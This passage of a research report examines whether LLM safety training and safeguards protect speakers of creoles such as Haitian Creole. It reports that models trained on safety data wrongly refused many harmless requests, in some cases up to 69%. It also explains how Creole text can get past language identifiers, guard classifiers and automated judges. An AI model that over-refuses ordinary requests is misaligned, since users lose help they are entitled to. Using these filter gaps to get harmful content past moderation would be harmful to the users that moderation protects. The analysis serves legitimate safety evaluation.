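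−η(*g*H · *g*F + α|*g*H|²).

The second term always helps. With French data alone, α is 0, and the effect on Haitian depends on whether French and Haitian data push the shared neurons in the same direction. If being close to French protects Haitian, *g*H · *g*F should be larger for French than for an unrelated language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that many low-resource languages shared few safety neurons with English, and that strengthening the English ones helped only languages that already used them.

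Miao and colleagues also trained Gemma with one language left out at a time, then tested it in that language. English was always among the training languages. The second column lists the left-out language's nearest relative among the other training languages.

| Language left out | Nearest relative in training | AdvBench-x, before and after | MultiJail, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | English | 2.69%, 0.19% | 4.44%, 2.86% |
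| Bengali | Nepali | 4.81%, 1.35% | 13.02%, 7.30% |
| Nepali | Bengali | 3.85%, 0.58% | 13.65%, 2.86% |
| Hungarian | None | 2.12%, 0.58% | 9.21%, 4.44% |
| Korean | None | 4.81%, 0.58% | 10.16%, 1.90% |

Safety improved in every language that had no examples in the training data, but having a related language in the data made no visible difference. Korean, which had no relative in the data, improved more than Bengali, which had one. Afrikaans had little room to improve because Gemma seldom failed in it before the training. Harmful answers in Afrikaans on MultiJail fell from 14 to 9. The training languages did not include Dutch, the closest relative of Afrikaans, so the experiment did not test whether Dutch safety data protects Afrikaans.

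### Ten thousand examples in Hausa

If transfer fails, the obvious remedy is to train on safety data in the language itself. The October 2026 Hausa study, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, suggests how much work this can take. The researchers machine-translated 10,000 English safety examples into Hausa. People corrected 3,000 of them, restoring harmful meanings that the translation had softened and replacing Western settings with local ones. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 7B on either the corrected examples or all 10,000, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO.

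An automated judge scored every version as refusing all the harmful requests, so the useful comparisons are on other measures. All scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Helpfulness on harmless requests | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| Supervised, 3,000 corrected | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| Supervised, all 10,000 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
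| DPO added, 3,000 corrected | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| DPO added, all 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The model trained only on the corrected examples wrote better refusals but rejected four in ten harmless requests. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples improved all three scores. These results don't establish whether quality or quantity matters more, because no version was trained on 3,000 uncorrected examples or 10,000 corrected ones.

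DPO may simply have undone the supervised training. On every measure in the table, the model given DPO after the corrected examples scores within two points of the untrained model. In one printed example, a question about a Hausa millet dish, the untrained model and both DPO models reply in Chinese. The DPO results look too much like the untrained model's to support the researchers' conclusion that supervised training teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse.

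The supervised models did answer that question in Hausa. One described the dish as an organisation that looks after animals, and the judge, Google's Gemini, rated the answer helpful and of high quality. The helpfulness scores are therefore probably too high.

A model might learn more from the same number of examples in a creole, since it can draw on the lexifier to understand them. But models write creoles much worse than they read them, and the Hausa results suggest that safety training harms writing most.

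### Why the results conflict

The results differ partly because the teams trained different behaviours. A model can stop continuing toxic passages just by avoiding certain kinds of words, and a few dozen neurons seem to control those words in many languages. Refusing a harmful request requires identifying the user's intent, even when every word is polite, and then writing a refusal. Li and colleagues themselves contrast their result with earlier failures to transfer refusals.

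Model size is a weaker explanation. The smallest models in the toxicity experiment improved most, but Li and colleagues think this is probably because they retrained all of the parameters in those models, compared with less than 2% in the larger ones. Miao and colleagues changed an even smaller share of models with eight or nine billion parameters and still got large improvements, so it also matters which parameters change.

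The starting models differed too. Shen and colleagues had to teach a mostly English model from 2023 to refuse, while Miao and colleagues strengthened existing refusals in models with broader pretraining. If a model already refuses in English, training it on more examples may mainly extend those refusals to more languages.

The choice of languages probably matters most. Li and colleagues tested only high- and mid-resource languages, because their toxicity scorer supports no others. Miao and colleagues included Swahili and Nepali, but no language with as little data as Kamba or Igbo, for which Shen and colleagues found little gain. If so, safety training transfers to languages a model already represents well, and transfer to a creole would depend on how much the model's knowledge of the lexifier helps it represent the creole.

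### Singlish to English

A limited search found no experiment that trains refusals in a lexifier and tests them in its creole. The nearest one works in the opposite direction, from Singlish to English. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained a Southeast Asian version of Llama 3 8B on 25,000 examples built from Singaporean forum posts, then tested it in both Singlish and English.

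The training combined supervised fine-tuning with KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer instead of pairs of answers to compare. The share of harmful Singlish prompts that got a toxic answer fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, and refusals rose from 9.3% to 99.6%. On an English set of statements about minority groups, toxic answers fell from 19.5% to 5.9%. The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the drop on Singlish prompts is 83%. Refusals and toxic answers add up to more than 100%, so at least 8% of answers counted as both, possibly because some refusals repeated the offensive text.

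Safety training in Singlish therefore seems to carry over to English, but it may have revived some safety behaviour the model already had in English. No version of the model was trained on English alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how well safety training carries over from English to Singlish.

It also found, as a side result that matters for anyone designing that test, that the model often refused harmless prompts when its preference training included only harmful ones. After DPO on harmful prompts alone, it refused 69.4% of harmless prompts. After supervised fine-tuning plus KTO, it refused 30.6% of them when KTO used only harmful prompts, and 1.0% when KTO used harmless ones as well.

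### A test from French to Haitian Creole

The missing experiment would start from a model that can follow instructions but has had no safety training, since a commercial chatbot would already have learned to refuse requests in English. Researchers would train one copy on refusal examples in French, one on examples in Haitian Creole and one on examples in an unrelated language such as Indonesian, which, like French, uses the Latin alphabet and has plenty of text. A fourth copy would get no refusal examples. The three sets would contain the same requests and refusals, and native speakers would check each set, because a difference in translation quality would otherwise look like a difference in transfer.

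The Haitian-only version would also get extra practice in Haitian, so it might refuse more requests just because it understands the language better. To prevent this, all four versions should train on the same harmless questions and answers in all three languages, so that only the language of the refusals varies. Researchers would then check comprehension with new harmless questions in Haitian. If comprehension still differed, they could compare refusals only on requests that every version understood.

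The test set needs harmless requests that contain alarming words, in both French and Haitian. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) distinguishes a prompt's meaning from its surface wording, and proposes that models trained on stock refusals learn to associate them with the wording. A model safety-trained in French that refuses Haitian requests because they contain *touye* ("kill", from French *tuer*) would also refuse to explain how to kill weeds.

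Let *r* be the refusal rate on understood harmful requests in Haitian, with a subscript for the language of the refusal examples. The part of the Haitian-trained gain that comes from French being a relative is

*K* = (*r*French − *r*Indonesian) / (*r*Haitian − *r*none).

The refusal rates in the table are invented and show three possible outcomes.

| Refusal examples | Closeness protects | Any language works | Refusals do not transfer |
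|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Haitian | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *K* | 0.71 | 0 | 0.04 |

The result in the middle column is a real possibility, given how well Gemma did in Korean without safety data in a related language. Without the Indonesian version, researchers would mistake that result for an effect of closeness between languages. Native speakers should also score the answers, because most of the extra harm in Nigerian Pidgin would not have shown up in refusal rates alone.

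To test whether a model can get better at Haitian without getting better at refusing harmful requests in it, the researchers could repeat the experiments with a model first trained on much more Haitian text. If that model gives more harmful answers in Haitian than the original after both receive refusal training in French only, its better Haitian has made it less safe.

An experiment would need about 350 requests that the model understands per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 60% and 70%. Results also vary by chance between training runs. Li and colleagues averaged five runs for mGPT. Their larger models took about a day each to train, so training four versions five times each would take about 20 days of machine time. The Haitian examples would be the largest expense. The Hausa team had people correct 3,000 examples, and their model still refused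 40% of harmless requests.

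## Deployed safeguards: language identification, moderation classifiers and automated judges

Companies that run chatbots usually have safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. These may include separate programs that check a user's message before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. If these filters work in Haitian Creole, they could catch harmful answers that the model should have refused to give. But they will help Creole speakers least if they are weakest in the same languages as the model.

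### How a Creole message gets past the filters

When someone sends a harmful request in Haitian Creole, a small program typically guesses the language first, though designs vary between services. If it guesses French or an unrelated language, every later step may use the wrong tools.

The message then goes to a moderation classifier, also called a guard model, which labels text safe or unsafe. The classifier may never have seen Haitian in training. Some services therefore translate the message into English first, but a mistranslated threat can then look harmless. The model's answer goes through the same checks. Later, an automated judge, usually another language model, may grade a sample of conversations so that the company knows how often its safeguards fail. If the judge reads Haitian badly, it will miss the earlier mistakes.

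The table follows 100 harmful Haitian answers through such a system. All the figures are invented.

| Language label | Answers with this label | Share the filter catches | Answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 70 | 80% | 56 |
| French | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Tagalog | 10 | 10% | 1 |

The filter catches 67 of the 100. In the earlier invented example, the model gave harmful answers to 10% of requests in the standard language and 55% in the close variety. If the filter catches 90% of those answers in the standard language and 67% in the close variety, users receive harmful answers to 1% of requests in the standard language and 18% in the close variety. Filtering lowers both rates but raises the ratio between them from 5.5 to 18.

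The real gap could be larger, because this calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If unfamiliar spelling helps a request get past the model, it will probably help the answer get past the filter too.

### Telling a creole from its lexifier

Lent and colleagues ran their language identifier on creole sentences. It scored the Singlish sentence *treat him makah lah* as 88% English, about the same as its score for the Nigerian Pidgin example. It tended to detect European languages that were not present. For the Haitian sentences, its third most common prediction was Tagalog, a language of the Philippines.

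In a moderation filter, mislabelling Haitian Creole as Tagalog would do more damage than mislabelling Nigerian Pidgin as English. The Pidgin text goes to the English classifier, which is usually the best one available and covers most of the words, while the Haitian text goes to tools built for a language that shares almost no vocabulary with it.

Haitian is easier to identify than Nigerian Pidgin. According to *KréyoLID* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2025), Haitian is well represented in language identification tests, while Nigerian Pidgin remained one of the hardest languages to detect even when earlier researchers combined several methods. To find web pages in French-based creoles, Dent and colleagues counted words that occur in a creole but not in French. They tested this method on 200 Wikipedia articles in French Guianese Creole mixed with 9,800 in French.

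| Distinctive words required | Creole articles found (of 200) | French articles wrongly accepted (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 1,068 |
| 5 | 158 | 4 |
| 10 | 118 | 0 |

If a whole article often contains fewer than ten distinctive words, a one-line chat message may contain only one or two. With a threshold that low, the method accepts many French texts. For Nigerian Pidgin, the available word list was full of ordinary English words about crime and pop culture, so a safety filter that used it might label English messages about crime as Pidgin. Dent and colleagues found in early tests that short phrases such as *no dey* worked better.

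Having too many possible labels also causes errors. GlotLID, an identifier that covers more than 1,600 languages, found 91% of the French Guianese Creole articles. When the researchers limited it to that creole, French and English, it found all of them and made no false identifications. Both results probably overstate its accuracy, because its training data included Wikipedia, but a service in Haiti could similarly limit its identifier to the few languages its users write.

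The opposite problem occurs when an identifier has no label for a creole. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) notes that the widely used tool *langid.py* has no label for Papiamento, so it labels every Papiamento message as another language. In *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), one identifier scored 0.99 out of 1 on Krio, and several others scored 0, presumably because they did not include Krio. Coverage can be good where developers aim for it. *AfroLID* (2022) includes nine creoles, and its reported mistakes include confusing closely related ones, such as Mauritian and Seychellois, which would probably make little difference to a filter.

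Scores on clean test sentences may overstate how well language identification works on chat messages. Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) report in *CommonLID* that existing tests overestimate accuracy on web text for many languages. Chat messages are often messier than web pages.

Language identification and cleaning also determine how much creole text developers have for training. FineWeb-2, a large web collection, set aside about 4.5 million documents labelled Haitian Creole as doubtful. Using a word count, Dent and colleagues accepted 351,000 of these, more than the 223,000 they accepted from the portion FineWeb-2 kept.

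### Several correct labels

A message can also be valid in two closely related languages. *Molyé* (2024), a study of early French creoles, points out that giving such a message both labels is more accurate than choosing one. Patois near the English end of the continuum is an obvious example.

The creole competition at WMT26 includes a language identification task, because collecting more creole text from the web requires reliable identification. The organisers want to explore allowing more than one label per text, since contact languages overlap so much that several can be plausible. They expect other information, such as a page's title, web address or location, to help decide between them. A chat service could use the user's earlier messages or chosen language in the same way.

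Speakers also mix languages within a message. *Beyond Bilingual*, which studied conversations in four languages, found standard language identifiers unsuitable because they do not directly detect several languages in one message. GlotLID has a label for Papiamento, but used alone, it would have undercounted the mixing.

Multiple labels would let a service run more than one safety classifier on a message. If a message could be Patois or English, the service could send it to both an English classifier and one trained on Patois, and block it if either classifier flags it. This would produce more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, the two together wrongly flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

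### Classifiers outside their training languages

Guard models vary widely in how many languages they cover. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) lists one language for two of the models it compares, eight for Meta's Llama Guard 3, 17 for PolyGuard and 29 for DuoGuard.

The usual measure of a classifier is the F1 score,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of flagged texts that are really unsafe and *R* is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts for testing toxicity, as reported in *OpenGuardrails* (2025). The last column covers languages outside the ten that the source lists separately.

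| Guard model | English | French | Arabic | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 49.4 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 74.8 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 91.5 | 90.7 | 88.2 | 83.6 |

WildGuard works very well in English but is nearly useless in Arabic. Its score drops 19 points from English to French, so even if its French performance carried over fully to Haitian Creole, Haitian speakers would have a weaker filter than English speakers. Qwen3Guard loses less than a point in French and about eight in the other languages, which shows that a guard model can work well outside English. Llama Guard's scores hardly change across languages, but only because it also does poorly in English.

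Bansal and Mishra, of Repello AI, built a classifier that relies on closeness between languages. They started from XLM-R, sorted its 100 languages into eight clusters by how similarly the model represents them, and trained it on safety examples in 13 high-resource languages drawn from all the clusters. Languages without examples should benefit from the training on others in their cluster. Bansal and Mishra tested the classifier on languages including Afrikaans and Galician, and report that it outperforms others of its size.

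This is encouraging for close varieties in general, but less so for Haitian, because XLM-R's training data did not include Haitian and the 13 languages do not include French. The non-English tests also used machine translations, which tend to be more standard than what people type. Other developers have started to include creoles. The benchmarks for *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard model for AI agents, cover 133 languages, including Haitian Creole and Sango.

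The most detailed test of guard models in low-resource languages, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), covers ten African languages, none of them a creole. For each generated local scenario, it has two safe and two unsafe prompts, so a classifier could not succeed just by recognising a sensitive topic. Three native speakers checked whether each prompt was safe. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less on an F1 averaged over safe and unsafe prompts, where random guessing would score about 50%.

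Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, which would leave creole speakers with too little protection, while most of the other models flagged too many harmless prompts and would block ordinary questions. General-purpose chatbots from the large companies made far fewer errors of both kinds, so one of them might work better as a filter.

Azime and colleagues also trained a small 270-million-parameter classifier on their data, and it performed about as well as some models up to 30 times larger. A creole classifier could therefore run on little computing power. Most of the work would go into building the dataset, since the African set has nearly 2,000 prompts per language and needed native speakers to check them.

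### Judges that nobody has checked

A small study, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026), shows that results can depend heavily on the judge. Gaikwad machine-translated 100 harmful English requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog and sent all six versions to Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest of Meta's guard models in that series, then labelled the answers safe or unsafe without translation, whatever language they were in.

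A quarter of the requests tested whether the model would reproduce copyrighted text. Gaikwad dropped these, leaving 75 requests per language, because the model could recite English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, which meant the requests measured ability rather than safety. Llama Guard flagged none of the English answers as unsafe, but it flagged 35 of the 375 answers in the other five languages (9.3%). Gaikwad calculates that the probability of such an uneven split arising by chance is 0.0013.

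That test treats the 375 answers as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests. No language had more than eight unsafe answers, and as few as ten requests could account for all 35. The difference from English still looks real within single languages. The same kind of test gives p-values of about 0.003 for Swahili (8 of 75 answers unsafe) and 0.03 for Tagalog (5 of 75).

Of the 35 unsafe responses, 24 came from the 25 requests that included background text and 11 from the 50 plain requests. Plain requests in the other languages therefore led to unsafe responses only 4% of the time.

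The bigger uncertainty is the judge, because no speaker of the five languages checked its labels. Let *t* be the true share of unsafe answers, *s* the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured share is

*m* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*), so *t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If the judge catches every unsafe answer but wrongly flags 9.3% of safe ones, *t* is 0 and every flagged answer is a false alarm. If it never raises a false alarm but catches only 60% of unsafe answers, *t* is 15.6%. By the formula, the measured rates are a lower bound only if false alarms are rare, though Gaikwad suggests treating them as one because machine translation loses slang and local references.

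Gaikwad checked the translations by keeping only requests on which two translation systems roughly agreed, which changed the rate in each language by at most 2.4 points. Gaikwad did not check the automated judge. In the Nigerian Pidgin study, by contrast, Anyanwu and colleagues had native speakers score the answers.

Automated judges can also misclassify bad writing as caution. Azime and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade models separately on how well they handled safe and unsafe prompts and on how well they wrote. Each cell in the table gives the average score for the ten African languages, then the score for English, both out of 100.

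| Model | Handling of safety | Language quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 / 98.8 | 86.2 / 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 / 87.5 | 46.8 / 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 / 66.9 | 6.4 / 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 / 76.0 | 8.4 / 74.1 |

Models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were broken or incomplete. A judge that looks only for refusals or harmful content may count such answers as safe. Gaikwad tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has a language score of 8.4, so some of its "safe" answers in Swahili and Yoruba may have been too garbled to harm anyone.

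GPT-5.6 Luna's high score may be slightly inflated because the same developer made the judge. Azime and colleagues chose that judge partly because others they tried blocked some prompts. A company that uses a judge with strict safeguards could get no grades for the conversations it most needs to check.

Programs that detect refusals have similar problems. An existing multilingual detector had an F1 score below 70 in both English and the African languages, while one that Azime and colleagues trained on their own data scored above 90 in both.

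Gaikwad recommends that every published benchmark state which languages and countries it covers. A clinic in Port-au-Prince choosing a chatbot would need the same information in the model's system card, the developer's safety report on a new model. It would also need to know who or what judged the answers, because a score in Haitian from an unchecked judge could be too high or too low.

### A Haitian video on Facebook

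The best-documented failure in a real service involves a social network rather than a chatbot. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a video of people entering a Haitian police station and trying to break into a cell holding a suspected gang member. The caption, in Haitian Creole, said in part that the police could do nothing. Near the end, someone shouts a phrase containing *bwa kale*, the name of a vigilante movement. Meta, Facebook's owner, interpreted the phrase as a call to lynch the prisoner.

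A literal translation of the phrase would probably miss that meaning. The movement was also new, so a classifier trained a year earlier would have had little chance to learn the meaning. A better language label or more French training data would not have solved this, because the threat depended on recent events in Haiti.

Eleven days after the video appeared, one of Meta's Trusted Partners (outside organisations that report dangerous content) warned that it might incite violence. Meta took about eight more days to remove it, and by then it had about 200,000 views. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the video broke the rules on incitement. A majority still ordered Meta to restore it, reasoning that the danger had fallen after nearly three weeks and that the public interest outweighed the remaining risk. A minority thought the risk of retaliation remained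 high.

The Board attributed the delay to too little investment in moderating content in Haiti, and noted that Meta relies heavily on partners' reports there. The published summary does not cover how well Meta's software processes Haitian Creole, so it is unclear whether an automated filter missed the threat in the caption or never examined the caption at all.

The Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it handles partners' reports, particularly where it has few or no tools for finding harmful content itself. In *Haitian Police Station Video*, Meta accepted the recommendation and promised to share details with the Board by the end of 2024. Its commitments concern how it handles reports and include nothing specific to Haitian Creole.
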